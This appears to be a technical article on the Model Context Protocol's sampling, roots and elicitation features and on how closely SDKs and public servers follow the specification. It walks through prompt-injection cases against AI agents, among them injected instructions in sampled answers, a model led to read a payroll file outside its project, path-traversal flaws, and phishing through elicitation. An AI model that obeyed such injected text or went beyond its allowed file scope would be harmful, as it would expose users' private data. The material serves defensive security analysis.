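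In the second demonstration, the model's answer contained an instruction that became part of the conversation, and the assistant followed it when the user asked further questions. The instruction was harmless (it made the assistant speak like a pirate), but a serious attacker would choose a harmful one. Unit 42 recommends that hosts filter instruction-like text out of the model's answers. Removing sampling would not fix this weakness, because a malicious server writes its own tool results, and those enter the conversation whether or not a model helped to produce them.

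In the third demonstration, the model called a tool that wrote a file to the user's disk. The answer mentioned the file, but inside the summary, where the user was unlikely to notice it. The missing check was a permission prompt before the tool ran. The malicious server supplied the tool itself, and a local server can usually write files without a model's help, so the finding would matter more if the tool belonged to a different server. Unit 42 considered this possible but did not demonstrate it.

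Unit 42's tests show that the attacks can work, but not how often, because it tested one product and reported no success rates. Its broader conclusion, that sampling relies on implicit trust and lacks strong built-in controls, fits the specification, where nearly every safeguard is a SHOULD. Unit 42's proposed defences include fixed templates that keep the server's text separate from the user's, limits on how often a server can make requests, and isolation from the conversation's history. A host can apply all of these without changing the protocol.

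### The case for deprecation

In April 2026, *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026) proposed retiring sampling. The proposal, which became SEP-2577, describes the three features as having the lowest ratio of adoption to complexity in the protocol and gives several reasons for deprecating sampling.

Few clients supported sampling, even though it had been available since November 2024. In September, Azzam (2025) reported in *The Lowest Common Denominator Trap* that Visual Studio Code's GitHub Copilot extension and the coding agent Amp supported it, while Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini did not. Azzam, who works on the server framework FastMCP, added that most server developers had to skip the feature because a server that relied on it would fail for nearly everyone. That gave client developers little reason to add it.

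Van Gent also argues that sampling is hard to implement correctly. The client needs an approval interface, logic for choosing a model, security checks and, since SEP-1577, support for tool loops. Chafik had hoped that SEP-1577 would simplify clients by making context support optional. Less than seven months after he filed it, van Gent cited its main addition, tool loops, as part of the argument for dropping sampling.

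Servers can also call a model provider directly, which lets them choose the model and its settings and receive the answer as the model writes it. Van Gent considered turning the three features into optional extensions instead, but rejected this because software must treat an extension as absent unless the other side offers it. Adding that logic to existing libraries across several protocol versions would have been complex and error-prone.

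Van Gent calls sampling the most security-sensitive of the three features because it can be used for prompt injection and data extraction. He concludes that deprecation is "net positive" for security and introduces no new concerns.

### Does removal make users safer?

The net-positive claim is right about the client. Once a host no longer supports sampling, a malicious server cannot use it to consume the user's tokens or send prompts to the user's model, so Unit 42's first attack fails. But Van Gent does not discuss what happens to legitimate servers that still need a model.

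| | Sampling | Direct call by the server |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the model and provider | The host, with suggestions from the server | The server's developer |
| Who pays | The user or the host's maker | Whoever owns the key the server uses |
| Who outside the server can review the prompt | The user, if the host shows it | Nobody |
| Who outside the server can stop the model's tool calls | The user, if the host asks | Nobody |

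If the file server calls a provider directly, it bypasses the host and sends the user's meeting notes to a company the user may never have chosen. Vaz argues in favour of sampling that direct calls happen inside the server, where users cannot see, edit or reject what the model receives. The notes may also contain injected text. With sampling, the host could at least show the user which tools the model wanted to call as a result, whereas only the server's developer can add that check to a direct call.

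This loss is limited, because sampling gave users oversight only of servers that chose to use it, and only in hosts that displayed the requests. A malicious server that can read the notes and reach the internet can send data elsewhere without using sampling.

With direct calls, each server that uses a model needs its own credentials, billing and rate limits, a problem Vaz calls "API key sprawl". The company behind a remote server can keep its key on its own machines and pay the bill, but someone who runs a local server may have to supply a personal key. The user then still pays, and the server can make calls that the host can't see or limit. A malicious server could copy the key and keep using it until the user cancels it. Direct calls could therefore put these users' budgets at more risk than sampling did. They can reduce the risk by giving each server a separate key with a low spending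 limit, if their provider allows it.

The claim of a net gain holds for hosts that accepted sampling requests without showing them to anyone. Hosts that never declared sampling gain nothing, and Van Gent says most hosts never did. Users of a host with careful review may lose some protection when an honest server switches to direct calls. Low adoption makes both the gain and the loss small, and neither Van Gent nor Unit 42 measured them. A host can get the gain before removal if it stops declaring `sampling` now.

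### Objections and the removal date

Developers have objected more to the costs than to the security argument. *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026), by the software firm noze, calls sampling the most significant of the three deprecations, because server developers must now find a provider and pay for the tokens. That is easier for a company than for a volunteer who gives a server away.

Angie Jones, a vice president at the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts MCP, described sampling as one of her favourite features of the protocol. In *MCP Is Growing Up*, Jones (2026) acknowledged that direct calls can make servers less portable and make it harder to work across several providers. She still supported deprecating sampling because, she argued, a protocol that tries to cover every concern near an agent becomes harder to implement and understand. She also thought that model providers often handle access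 to models better.

Sampling was not fully portable either. Vaz's own list of difficulties includes uneven support for tools across clients and no guarantee that a particular model is available. A server developer who depends on one model's behaviour may prefer to pay for that model rather than accept whatever the client selects.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features*, the earliest revision that could remove sampling is the first one released on or after 28 July 2027. The core maintainers would still have to decide on the removal while preparing a release, and Jones expects it to require a separate proposal. Software that uses an older revision will keep the feature after the removal.

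Until then, clients and servers that support sampling SHOULD continue to declare it, and their libraries SHOULD warn developers who use it. New software SHOULD NOT add it unless it needs to work with existing software. Some server code has to change sooner. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* guide explains that the official TypeScript library's older function for requesting a completion fails on a connection that uses the new revision, so developers must use the multi round-trip form instead. Libraries also set their own removal dates. The independent library mcpkit plans to drop sampling in version 0.4, according to its *SEP-2577 Deprecations*.

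## Roots: telling a server which files to use

Roots, which the maintainers deprecated together with sampling, are the addresses of files or directories that the client suggests the server should work in. For example, when a user opens a project in a code editor, the editor's client can offer the project's folder as a root. The list of roots does not prevent a server from opening other files, although it looks like a set of access permissions and some developers have treated it as one.

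### How a server gets the list

Each root has an address, which MUST begin with `file://`, and may have a name for display:

```json
{
  "roots": [
    { "uri": "file:///home/user/projects/minutes", "name": "Meeting minutes" }
  ]
}
```

Under Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2025), a server could get the list of roots by sending the client a `roots/list` request, and the client could notify the server when the list changed. Under the current revision, a server has to wait until the client calls it, then ask for the list in a multi round-trip request.

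The current Model Context Protocol page on roots does not describe any notice that the list of roots has changed, but it still advises servers to cache the list. A server that does so may keep using a folder after the user has closed it. Since a host can send several conversations through one local process, the server might also apply one project's folders to a conversation about another project. The server can avoid both mistakes by requesting the list again on every call, but this adds a round trip each time.

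The client has the strictest duties, even though the server opens the files. Clients MUST expose only roots with appropriate permissions and check the addresses for path traversal, in which a path leads outside the folder it appears to be in. Servers SHOULD check every path against the roots. Clients SHOULD also ask the user before sharing the list of roots, because it reveals folder names. A server on another machine cannot open a `file://` address on the user's disk, but the address can still reveal the user's account name and project names.

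Some clients may declare the roots capability without their developers having decided to. Clients built with the official Go library declare it by default, according to Model Context Protocol's guide to that library, *Support for MCP client features*. A developer who does not want it has to set the client's capabilities explicitly.

### Guidance rather than access control

The November 2025 revision said that roots "define the boundaries of where servers can operate". The July 2026 revision calls them "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism" and adds that the protocol does not keep servers inside them. The maintainers corrected the description without changing the rule, which already said only that servers SHOULD respect roots.

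Their guide to client features explains what roots are good for. Model Context Protocol recommends them for trusted or vetted servers, where the aim is to prevent accidents rather than to stop malice. A well-behaved server can use the list to search the right project and avoid saving files in the wrong place. For actual security, the guide points to the operating system, through file permissions, sandboxing or both. (A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach.)

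Adobe's *Using roots to enforce scope*, last updated in May 2026, gives the opposite advice and tells developers to configure roots as "strict security boundaries". It sensibly recommends keeping roots narrow and leaving out folders that hold credentials or private data. But these steps alone only narrow the list of folders the server is asked to use, and don't stop it from opening others. According to Model Context Protocol's *Provide roots*, the server accesses the file system with its own permissions, and the official TypeScript library doesn't enforce the list on either the client or the server side.

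### A payroll file outside the project

Suppose a user opens `/home/user/projects/minutes` in an editor, which offers that folder as the only root. The user also has a payroll file at `/home/user/payroll/salaries.csv`. A document in the project contains an injected instruction, and the model follows it by calling the file server's reading tool with the payroll file's path. The server asks for the roots and receives the project folder.

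If the server respects roots, it compares the path with the list and returns an error. The injection fails, but only because the server's developer wrote the check correctly.

If the server ignores roots, it opens the payroll file. It runs under the user's account, so the operating system allows the read, and the salaries enter the model's context. The host can prevent this if it recognizes the path in the call's arguments, compares it with the project folder, and refuses to send the call if the path is outside it. However, a malicious server could open the payroll file while handling a call about the minutes. The host could not detect that from the messages, since none of them would mention the file.

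If the user runs the server in a sandbox that contains only the project folder, the operating system blocks the server from opening the payroll file. This works even if the server is faulty or malicious, and whether or not it requested the roots. The server can still read the minutes, change them if the sandbox allows writing, and send them elsewhere if it has network access.

Ordinary file permissions can give the same protection if the server runs under a separate account that cannot read the payroll folder. They do little when the user starts the server in the usual way, because the server then has the same file access as the user.

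### Confining a server in practice

Red Hat advises users to consider running local servers in a sandbox that gives them access only to what the user has explicitly allowed. Products differ in whether their sandboxes include MCP servers.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a built-in sandbox that is off by default. According to Anthropic, it covers only shell commands, so MCP servers run outside it. A user who turns it on could wrongly assume that it also confines the file server. Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime can confine the file server, by enclosing either a standalone MCP server or Claude Code together with its servers.

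Visual Studio Code lets users turn on a sandbox for each local server and set its file and network permissions, but only on macOS and Linux (Microsoft's *MCP configuration reference*).

Checking a sandbox's settings matters as much as turning it on. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's shell sandbox by default lets commands write only in the working directory but read nearly the whole computer. A file server under those limits could not alter the payroll file, but it could read it and return the salaries. To protect confidential files, a user has to restrict reading too.

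A container runs a program with its own view of the file system. The program can see only the user folders that somebody has mounted, meaning made available inside the container. The user can mount the minutes as read-only and leave the payroll folder out.

### The server's own list of allowed directories

Many file servers have a setting that resembles roots but works differently. The MCP project's reference filesystem server, whose manual is in the Glama server catalogue as *Filesystem MCP Server*, lets a user list allowed directories on the command line at startup and blocks operations anywhere else. This list is part of the server's configuration, so it works even with a client that doesn't support roots.

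The two lists can conflict. If the client supports roots, the reference server replaces all its allowed directories with the client's list. Suppose the user started the server with only the `minutes` folder, then opened the whole `projects` folder in the editor. The server would now accept requests for every project, even though the command line listed only `minutes`. The manual recommends roots because they let the list change without a restart, but the user may not realize that the narrower setting no longer applies.

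A host can prevent the replacement by not declaring `roots`, and the server then keeps its command-line list. Not declaring `roots` affects file access here only because this server's developers wrote it that way.

Other developers have been more cautious. Glama's *CLI Command Options* describes a server that ignores the client's roots unless the user turns them on. Glama's *Filesystem MCP* describes one that accepts folders from the client, but never the home folder itself, system folders or places where credentials are usually kept. These defaults are better because they limit the effect of a client's mistake, but the server still has to enforce them.

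### Two flaws in the reference server

The reference server checked each requested path before opening the file, to keep every file operation inside the directories its user had allowed. In 2025, Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate found two ways past that check, catalogued as CVE-2025-53110 and CVE-2025-53109.

The first flaw was that the server compared paths as plain text. It accepted any path that began with the same characters as an allowed directory, so it also accepted paths in a neighbouring folder whose name started with that directory's name.

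The second flaw involved symbolic links, which are file system entries that point to another location. Because of faulty error handling, the server could check the folder that held a link instead of the place the link led to. Someone able to call the server's tools could use this to read and change files elsewhere on the disk, and from there run code. The damage depended on the server's permissions, and Cymulate warned that people often run such software with more permissions than it needs.

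Beber reported the flaws on 30 March 2025. On 1 July, Anthropic released version 2025.7.1 of the server, which fixes both the text comparison (OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025)) and the handling of links (OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025)). The vulnerability database OSV rates each flaw 7.3 out of 10 for severity.

Every call was valid, so the protocol worked correctly throughout. A host that correctly checked paths itself could have caught the first flaw from the call's arguments, but it could not have caught the second from the messages alone, because the path in the call was inside an allowed directory. Neither flaw would have given access to other files if the server had run in a container with only the intended folders mounted. The model was no substitute for either safeguard. In Cymulate's test, Claude remarked that it had reached a directory outside its scope and that this might be a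 security vulnerability, but only after it had reached the directory.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol repository warn that its servers are educational examples and not ready for production. The same kind of mistake has appeared in servers by other developers. Tenable's *CVE-2025-67366* describes one that checked a path before following its links, then followed them when it read the file. OSV's *GHSA-j893-m93w-jwjw* (2026) records a third server that did not resolve links to their real locations. Three cases are too few to show how common the problem is, but they show the risk of leaving each server's developers to write their own check. It is safer to resolve every link first and then test whether the real location is inside an allowed folder. The server in *Filesystem MCP* does this, according to its manual.

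### Why the maintainers deprecated roots

Van Gent proposed retiring roots for three reasons. Few clients offered them and few servers relied on them. Their meaning was vague because servers did not have to respect them. Developers also had more explicit ways to give a server its working directory.

His security argument is that roots reveal part of the user's file system, which a server could use to look for files outside the intended folders. Removing roots adds little security for local servers, because a malicious program running under the user's account can list the folders itself, and most of the replacements for roots also reveal at least one path. His argument is stronger for remote servers, which may never receive the user's folder names without roots.

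Removing roots also deprives honest servers of a standard way to detect that the user has switched projects. Claude Code gives each local server an environment variable containing the project's folder, but the variable doesn't change when the user adds another folder during a session. For servers that limit their own file access, Anthropic's documentation therefore recommends `roots/list`, which returns the launch directory and every folder the user has added since, so some developers may want to keep the feature.

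### What the replacements enforce

The specification tells developers to use tool parameters, resource addresses or server configuration instead of the roots feature. *Provide roots* says more bluntly that "nothing replaces it", so developers should give the server its paths directly. A different party chooses the folder under each option.

A tool parameter passes the path as an argument of the call, which makes the scope of a single action clear and lets the host inspect the path or show it to the user. But the model normally fills in the arguments, and in the payroll example it was following an injected instruction. Something other than the model's choice of path must therefore determine whether the server may open it.

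A resource address identifies an item that the server offers for reading. The server's developer decides which items exist, so a server for meeting minutes could offer each set of minutes and nothing else. This exposes less than a tool that accepts any path. The host can decline to request an item, but it cannot see which files the server opens to produce it.

Server configuration is the best of the three for a lasting limit, because a person chooses the folders before the model reads anything. An injected instruction cannot widen the list through an ordinary tool call unless the server has a tool for that or can write to its own settings file. Changing the folders usually requires a restart. However, the reference server's flaws were in this kind of setting, so a well-chosen list does not help if the server checks it badly.

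| Method | Who sets the boundary | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Roots | The host, usually from the folders the user has open | The server; the host can also refuse paths it sees in a call |
| Tool parameter | Usually the model, call by call | The server; the host can also refuse paths it sees in a call |
| Resource address | The server's developer | The server |
| Server configuration | The user or an administrator | The server |
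| Sandbox or container | The user or an administrator | The operating system |

Configuration and a sandbox work well together. The reference server's manual includes a setup in which a container holds only the folders the user has mounted, and the server may use only the directory that contains them. If the model tries to open a payroll file that isn't mounted, the server can return a clear error. If the server's check fails, the file is still out of reach because it isn't in the container.

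## Elicitation: servers asking the user a question

Elicitation is the only one of MCP's three client features that the maintainers have not deprecated. The server writes the question and the host displays it, so the user relies on the question being honest and on the host showing which server sent it.

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines two modes. In form mode, the client displays a form and returns the user's answers to the server. In URL mode, the server supplies a web address, and the user interacts with that page directly. Form mode came first, in the June 2025 revision. Barbettini and Dawson (2025) proposed URL mode in SEP-1036, *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions*, and the maintainers added it that November.

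### What a form can ask

A form request contains a message in ordinary language and a schema that lists the fields. The Model Context Protocol guide to client features uses the example of a travel server that needs approval before it books a holiday. A shortened request of that kind looks like this:

```json
{
  "method": "elicitation/create",
  "params": {
    "mode": "form",
    "message": "Book this trip to Barcelona for $3,000?",
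    "requestedSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "confirm": { "type": "boolean", "title": "Book the trip" },
        "seat": { "type": "string", "enum": ["window", "aisle"] }
      },
      "required": ["confirm"]
    }
  }
}
```

The client could turn this into a checkbox and a menu. A schema may contain only text, numbers, yes/no values and choices from a list, without nesting. This keeps the form simple to draw. Users must be able to review and change their answers before the client sends them. Both client and server SHOULD check the answers against the schema.

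The server can also give each field a default value, which clients SHOULD pre-fill. A default is risky for a confirmation, because a user who clicks straight through would approve a box the server had already ticked. The guide's full example avoids this problem by giving the confirmation no default and making "no" the default for optional travel insurance.

### Accept, decline and cancel

In either mode, the client returns one of three actions:

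- `accept` means that the user agreed. In form mode, the answers come with it.
- `decline` means that the user explicitly refused, for example by clicking "No".
- `cancel` means that the user dismissed the question without choosing, for example by pressing Escape.

A server might offer an alternative after a refusal and ask again later after a dismissal. Neither gives it permission to book the trip.

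In URL mode, `accept` means only that the user agreed to open the page. The user might then close it without paying or logging in, and the client would not know. Under the November 2025 revision, the server could notify the client when the user had finished. The maintainers removed that notification in July 2026 because, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the client now learns the outcome by retrying the original call.

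An `accept` does not prove that a person answered. The documentation for mcp-use, a library for building clients, includes a sample handler that accepts forms with their default values. This is convenient for a demonstration, but if a developer copied the handler into a product, it could send servers consent that no user had given.

### Why secrets bypass the client

Servers MUST NOT use forms to request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials, and MUST use URL mode instead. An answer typed into a form passes through the client, which might log it. According to Vercel's *Form mode vs URL mode in MCP elicitation*, the answer also passes through the model's context. Injected text could then lead the model to pass the secret to another tool. In URL mode, the user types the secret into a web page, and neither the client nor the model receives it.

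Barbettini and Dawson also considered having the client log in to outside services and give the resulting tokens to the server. They rejected this because MCP's security rules forbid servers from passing such tokens through to other services. For payments, every client would also have had to meet the card industry's security standard.

The ban covers only secrets that grant access or authorize transactions. A server may still use a form to ask for a name or email address, and the ban does not clearly cover government identity numbers or medical histories. It therefore reduces the risk of leaked credentials but does little to stop a server from collecting more personal information than it needs.

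URL mode also does not protect a secret from the server that requested it. If the page belongs to the server, the server's operator receives whatever the user enters. When a server needs access to another company's service, it can send the user to that company's login page and receive a token instead of the password. The server MUST NOT pass this token to the client, but a malicious server could still misuse the token.

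### Showing who is asking and where a link leads

The client MUST open the page in a way that prevents both the client and the model from reading it. On an iPhone, for example, the specification allows SFSafariViewController, a browser window that the surrounding app cannot inspect, but not WKWebView. The client therefore cannot warn the user about anything on the page, so it has to do its main checks before the page opens.

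The client MUST show the full address, make the domain clear and get the user's explicit consent. It MUST NOT fetch the page or any information about it before the user consents. It SHOULD highlight the domain, because an address can begin with a familiar name but belong to someone else. It SHOULD also warn about suspicious addresses, such as those containing Punycode, an encoding for international characters that can make one domain resemble another.

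Barbettini and Dawson's proposal allowed only addresses that use HTTPS, which encrypts the connection. The current specification weakens this to a recommendation ("SHOULD") for servers and exempts development environments. A host can restore the stricter rule by refusing addresses that don't use HTTPS.

Servers SHOULD NOT put clickable links in forms, and clients SHOULD NOT display them there. Barbettini and Dawson wanted links to appear only in URL mode so that client developers could handle them consistently. A client can enforce this by showing any address in a form as plain text. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors and coding agents, has adapted MCP's rules for handling these addresses.

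Even a client that follows every rule cannot show the user whether a site is trustworthy. Vercel notes that look-alike domains remain a phishing risk and that the specification leaves most trust signals to each client. The user has to recognize the right domain, and the only explanation of why the page is necessary is the server's own message.

In both modes, the client MUST also make clear which server is asking. The client can identify the connection the question arrived on, but showing only the server's name can mislead the user. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a malicious server whose name suggests that it is PayPal's official one. For a remote server, a host could show the domain next to the name, because the domain is harder to fake.

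### What the messages can prove

A client can declare support for forms, URLs or both, and an empty `elicitation` entry means forms only. The client can refuse questions asked outside the three permitted kinds of call, questions in a mode it did not declare, and forms with a forbidden structure. The server can reject answers that do not fit its schema. The protocol layer can enforce all of these rules.

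Some libraries make correct declarations easier. Cloudflare's *Agents can respond to MCP elicitation requests* (2026) describes a toolkit that declares only the modes for which the developer has written a handler. Without a handler, it declares no elicitation support, so the server should not send questions. The handler receives the question and an identifier for the server, but the developer has to write the code that shows both to the user.

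No message can prove that a server's stated reason for asking a question is true. The travel server might request a phone number for the airline, and its operator might then sell the number. Even if the client knows that the question is part of a booking call, it can't tell from that whether the booking requires the answer.

The schema does not reliably reveal requests for secrets either. It has text formats for email addresses, web addresses and dates, but none for passwords. A client can warn about a field labelled "API key", and the guide says that clients warn about suspicious requests, but a malicious server can avoid the warning by giving the field an innocent label. The rule that servers MUST NOT ask for secrets in forms therefore works only if the server follows it, and users of a malicious server have to notice the problem themselves.

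### When the wrong person opens the link

The specification describes a form of phishing in which both the server and the address are genuine. Alice, a malicious user, asks a legitimate server to connect an outside account, and the server gives her a link. She persuades Bob, who uses the same server, to open it. Bob logs in, believing he is connecting his account to his own identity on the server. If the server does not check who opened the link, it attaches Bob's account to Alice's identity, and she can use his account through the server.

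Bob cannot detect this by checking the domain, and his client never handled the request. The server MUST verify that the person who opens the page also started the request. In the specification's example, the link first leads to a page on the server's own site. That page compares the user logged in to the browser with the user whose client made the call, and continues to the outside login only if they match. The server must identify both users from credentials it can verify, since anyone can type somebody else's email address.

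### Evidence of deceptive questions

There is little published evidence on deceptive elicitation. Zhao and colleagues include "elicitation abuse" in their list of attacks by malicious servers. Their example is a restaurant-booking tool that offers a free meal in a lottery and asks for a government identity number to claim it. The ban on secrets in forms might not cover this request, because the number is not necessarily a credential.

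Zhao and colleagues built a test server for each of twelve attack categories and ran most of the servers 15 times on each combination of host and model. The server for the category that includes elicitation abuse succeeded every time. However, that category also covers other attacks, such as running malicious code, and the results do not show whether any run used elicitation. In a related test, a server got Claude Desktop to display an input form that requested unnecessary personal information. That form belonged to a prompt template, a different MCP feature. The test shows that a host may display such a form, but they did not measure how many people would fill it in.

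*MCP Phantom Task Injection*, by the security researcher Belt, describes a different failure. His test server treated a session identifier as proof of identity. Another person who obtained the identifier could start a task in the victim's session, and the server would then send its request for credentials to the victim. That person could then read the victim's answer. Telling the victim which server was asking would not have helped, because the request did come from the server the victim trusted.

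Belt built the server himself and used an automatic reply to simulate the victim, so the test does not show how a real user would react. Anthropic closed his report as "informative" because the server broke existing rules by requesting credentials in a form and not tying the session or the task to an authenticated user. Anthropic told the maintainers about the finding and agreed that the authentication requirements should be clearer. The server could have stopped the attack by checking the caller's identity. Under the current revision, which has no sessions, the question goes back to whoever made the call.

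Evidence about how hosts present questions is also limited. Vercel compared ten clients in August 2026, using their documentation, changelogs and source code. Eight supported forms, but only three clearly supported URL mode: Visual Studio Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cloudflare's toolkit. Claude Code's documentation described both modes, though users had reported a failure in URL mode. Claude.ai and Google's Gemini CLI supported neither. Vercel did not assess how clearly each client names the server or displays the address.

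If a client offers only forms, a server that needs an API key is supposed to refuse the call or get the key by another safe route, such as its own configuration. Developers may be tempted to ask for the key in a form instead. Barbettini and Dawson proposed URL mode partly because of this risk, which remains where clients still lack that mode.

### A server's confirmation and the host's permission prompt

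The database company Supabase illustrates the legitimate use of a confirmation. According to the July announcement, it planned to use elicitation to have users confirm queries that would delete data, and to confirm the cost of a new project before its tools create it (Model Context Protocol).

Supabase has a tool named `confirm_cost`, which the model must call before it creates a project or a branch (a separate development copy of a database). The model makes that call, so the server cannot verify that the model asked the user first. With elicitation, the server sends a question to the user through the client. This could catch a mistake by the model or a call prompted by injected text, as long as the host shows the question to a person.

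A permission prompt from the host may look similar, but it protects the user in a different way.

| | Server's confirmation | Host's permission prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to ask | The server's developer | The host's developer, the user or an administrator |
| When it appears | After the server receives the call | Before the client sends the call |
| What it can show | Consequences that the server knows, such as the price | The tool's name and arguments |
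| Who has to behave honestly | The server and the host | The host |

The server's confirmation request is useful because the host often lacks the relevant facts. A host can show that the model wants to create a Supabase project, but it may not know the price. It may not know the price of the Barcelona trip either if the call contains only a booking number.

A malicious server can skip the question, or ask about one action and perform another. By the time it asks, it has already received the call's arguments, so the user cannot take back any private data in them by declining. The host's permission prompt appears before the call is sent, so declining there keeps the call from reaching the server. Once the user approves, however, the prompt does not limit what the server does.

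Hosts should therefore keep their own prompts even for servers that ask for confirmation, and make the two look different. Otherwise a server could word its question to resemble the host's prompt, and the user might think the host had checked the claim.

An automatic answer to a server's question is safe only if it is a rejection. According to Vercel, Codex's approval policies determine whether questions reach the user or are automatically rejected. If an honest server asks whether to delete data, a rejection leaves the data in place. An automatic acceptance would remove the protection that the server's developer had tried to add.

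## How closely software follows the specification

Most developers build clients and servers with a software development kit (SDK) instead of writing MCP messages by hand. If an SDK leaves out a rule, most software built with it will probably lack that rule too.

### Counting the clauses

*Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) divides the specification into 275 clauses and sorts them by how strictly they bind developers.

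| Type of clause | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MUST in all circumstances | 59 | 21.5% |
| MUST under a stated condition | 78 | 28.4% |
| SHOULD, MAY and other weaker wording | 138 | 50.2% |

They treat only the 59 unconditional clauses as mandatory and describe the other 78.5% as optional. A conditional MUST might, for example, apply only to servers reached over HTTP. A developer can avoid it by building a local server, but it binds anyone who builds an HTTP server. If both kinds of MUST count as requirements, 137 clauses (49.8%) are mandatory.

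The paper tested the 2025-06-18 revision, which it misdates as 2025-06-08 in one place. The November 2025 revision had already replaced that version when the paper appeared in March 2026, and the July 2026 revision has since changed many of the rules. The results therefore describe older kits and rules.

### What the kits left out

Yang and colleagues examined all ten official kits, each written for a different programming language. Their tool listed the function calls in each kit's code and the conditions for running them. It then selected the code relevant to each clause of the specification and asked a language model whether the kit implemented that clause. The 2,750 checks cost $541.87.

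The tool reported 1,270 departures from the specification, with counts ranging from 80 in the Go kit to more than 200 in the PHP kit. Some of these don't break any rules, because a kit may leave out anything marked MAY.

To measure the tool's accuracy, experts reviewed 20 reported departures and 20 clauses the tool had passed in each kit. They confirmed 86% of the departures and found that 13.5% of the passed clauses were missing. Applying each kit's error rates to its own totals gives about 1,100 real departures among those reported and about 180 that the tool missed. The overall count is therefore probably about right, but individual findings are less reliable. For example, 7 of the 20 departures reviewed in the Python kit were false alarms.

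Several totals in the paper are wrong. The implemented clauses add up to 1,488, not 1,588, and the departures from non-mandatory clauses add up to 995, not 1,015. The PHP kit has 211 departures in the results table but 202 in the text, and only 202 fits a total of 275 clauses. These errors barely affect the overall figure of 1,270.

A larger problem is that the paper's figures don't support its conclusion that developers tend to follow the mandatory rules and skip the optional ones. Most departures concern clauses that the paper calls optional, but it calls most of the clauses optional. The ten kits missed 275 of 590 opportunities to implement an unconditional MUST (47%) and 995 of the 2,160 other opportunities (46%). On these figures, the wording of a rule made almost no difference to whether a kit implemented it.

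Some missing MUSTs are not the fault of the kits' developers. For example, servers MUST implement access controls, but a kit's developers cannot know who should have access to a particular company's records. Still, the figures weaken the paper's recommendation to turn the most important SHOULDs into MUSTs, because that would help only if somebody also checked compliance.

### Which departures are dangerous

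A second stage of the analysis used a language model to judge which departures an attacker could exploit. It selected 1,265 of the 1,270, so it did little to separate dangerous departures from harmless ones. Yang and colleagues did not demonstrate an attack for each. They describe a few cases that maintainers acknowledged, all in the Python kit:

- The client checked that an access token existed and had not expired, but not which authorization server had issued it. It could therefore send one server a token meant for another, which the specification forbids with a MUST NOT. A check in the client would have prevented this.
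- The kit did not automatically announce changes to a server's tools, although servers that had declared support for such notices SHOULD send them. A host might not learn that a description its user had reviewed was now different.
- The kit offered no way to limit pings, the messages that test whether the other side is still responding. Either side could overload the other. The specification says that their frequency SHOULD be configurable.

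The missing notice of changes matters less than the paper suggests, because its threat model assumes a malicious server, which could choose not to announce its changes whatever development kit it used. Fixing the kit would help users of honest servers, but the host has to compare the tool descriptions itself to catch a dishonest one.

Maintainers acknowledged 20 of the team's 26 reports. They confirmed all three that went through MCP's private security channel. Of 20 reports about the Python kit, 15 received the label "ready for work", and five of those also received one of the two highest priorities. Maintainers closed the remaining five Python reports as duplicates of a proposal on conformance testing. The Go and TypeScript maintainers each confirmed one report.

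These responses are better evidence of missing features than of danger. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* defines "ready for work" to mean only that an issue has enough information for somebody to start. The public reports also described no attacks. The high priorities and private confirmations are stronger evidence that some of the omissions were serious. Because 20 of the 26 reports concerned one kit, the acceptance rate cannot be applied to all ten kits.

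### Servers on the open internet

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) examined how people configure the servers they put online, which studying kits cannot show. Padilla searched for servers four times between 15 and 24 July 2026, using eleven sources that included package registries, MCP directories and internet scanners. An address counted as a server if it completed the MCP handshake, and the search found 640. A program called Corvus then tested 414 of them by examining their declared tools and sending them requests. Padilla left out denial-of-service tests to avoid disrupting the servers.

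Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access through a token. The paper sometimes calls these servers unauthenticated, but a server without OAuth may still require an API key or a fixed token. Only one of the four searches counted servers that let anyone use their tools without a credential, and it found 106 among 464 (23%).

Both percentages probably overstate the problem among all internet-facing servers. Padilla excluded servers that refused the handshake for lack of a credential, and these are likely to have the strictest access controls. A server without a login may also be harmless if it only searches public documents.

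A more worrying finding was that 687 tools appeared to let a caller run shell commands without a credential. Padilla identified them from their names, descriptions and parameters, and sent only harmless test commands. Some may run in a sandbox that limits the damage, and one server can offer several of them. But an operator who exposes even one such tool without a login or a sandbox could lose control of the machine.

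Padilla confirmed 68 vulnerabilities by hand and had published 19 of them when the paper appeared. Three examples show the range:

- A document-search server put a caller's text into a database query without making it safe. A caller could change what the query returned.
- A tool for fetching web pages accepted any address. It could apparently reach a cloud provider's internal service, which can hold credentials.
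- A server inserted a caller's text into the instructions for its own language model. The caller could override those instructions.

The servers' developers fixed all three. Padilla blames each on poor input checking, and the server was the right place to fix it. Corvus reported many more problems than the 68, including possible command injection on 38 servers, but Padilla has not yet measured how often these automatic findings are wrong.

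A remote scan cannot reach servers that run on users' own machines, which may be the majority. It also cannot observe the host, so it does not show whether a user would have seen a permission prompt before a dangerous tool ran. Of the 464 servers found on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later, but the scan does not show why. Their operators might have repaired, moved or switched them off. The scan relied on the old handshake, so a repeat would also need `server/discover` to find servers that support only the July revision.

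### Optional rules, broken rules and ordinary bugs

Many of the flaws in MCP servers would be flaws in any software. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) ran automatic code analysis on 222 open-source Python servers and found at least one weakness from a standard catalogue of programming errors in 191 of them (86.0%). A match does not prove that an attacker could exploit the weakness, so this figure cannot be compared directly with Padilla's confirmed vulnerabilities. MCP can make such bugs easier to reach, because injected text can influence a tool's arguments.

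The failures in these studies have different causes and need different remedies.

| Failure | Cause | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A server offers powerful tools without a login | Optional rule: MCP does not require authorization | The server's operator |
| A kit does not announce changed tools | Optional rule: a SHOULD | The kit's developers, for honest servers |
| A client sends a token to the wrong server | Mandatory rule ignored | The developers of the kit or client |
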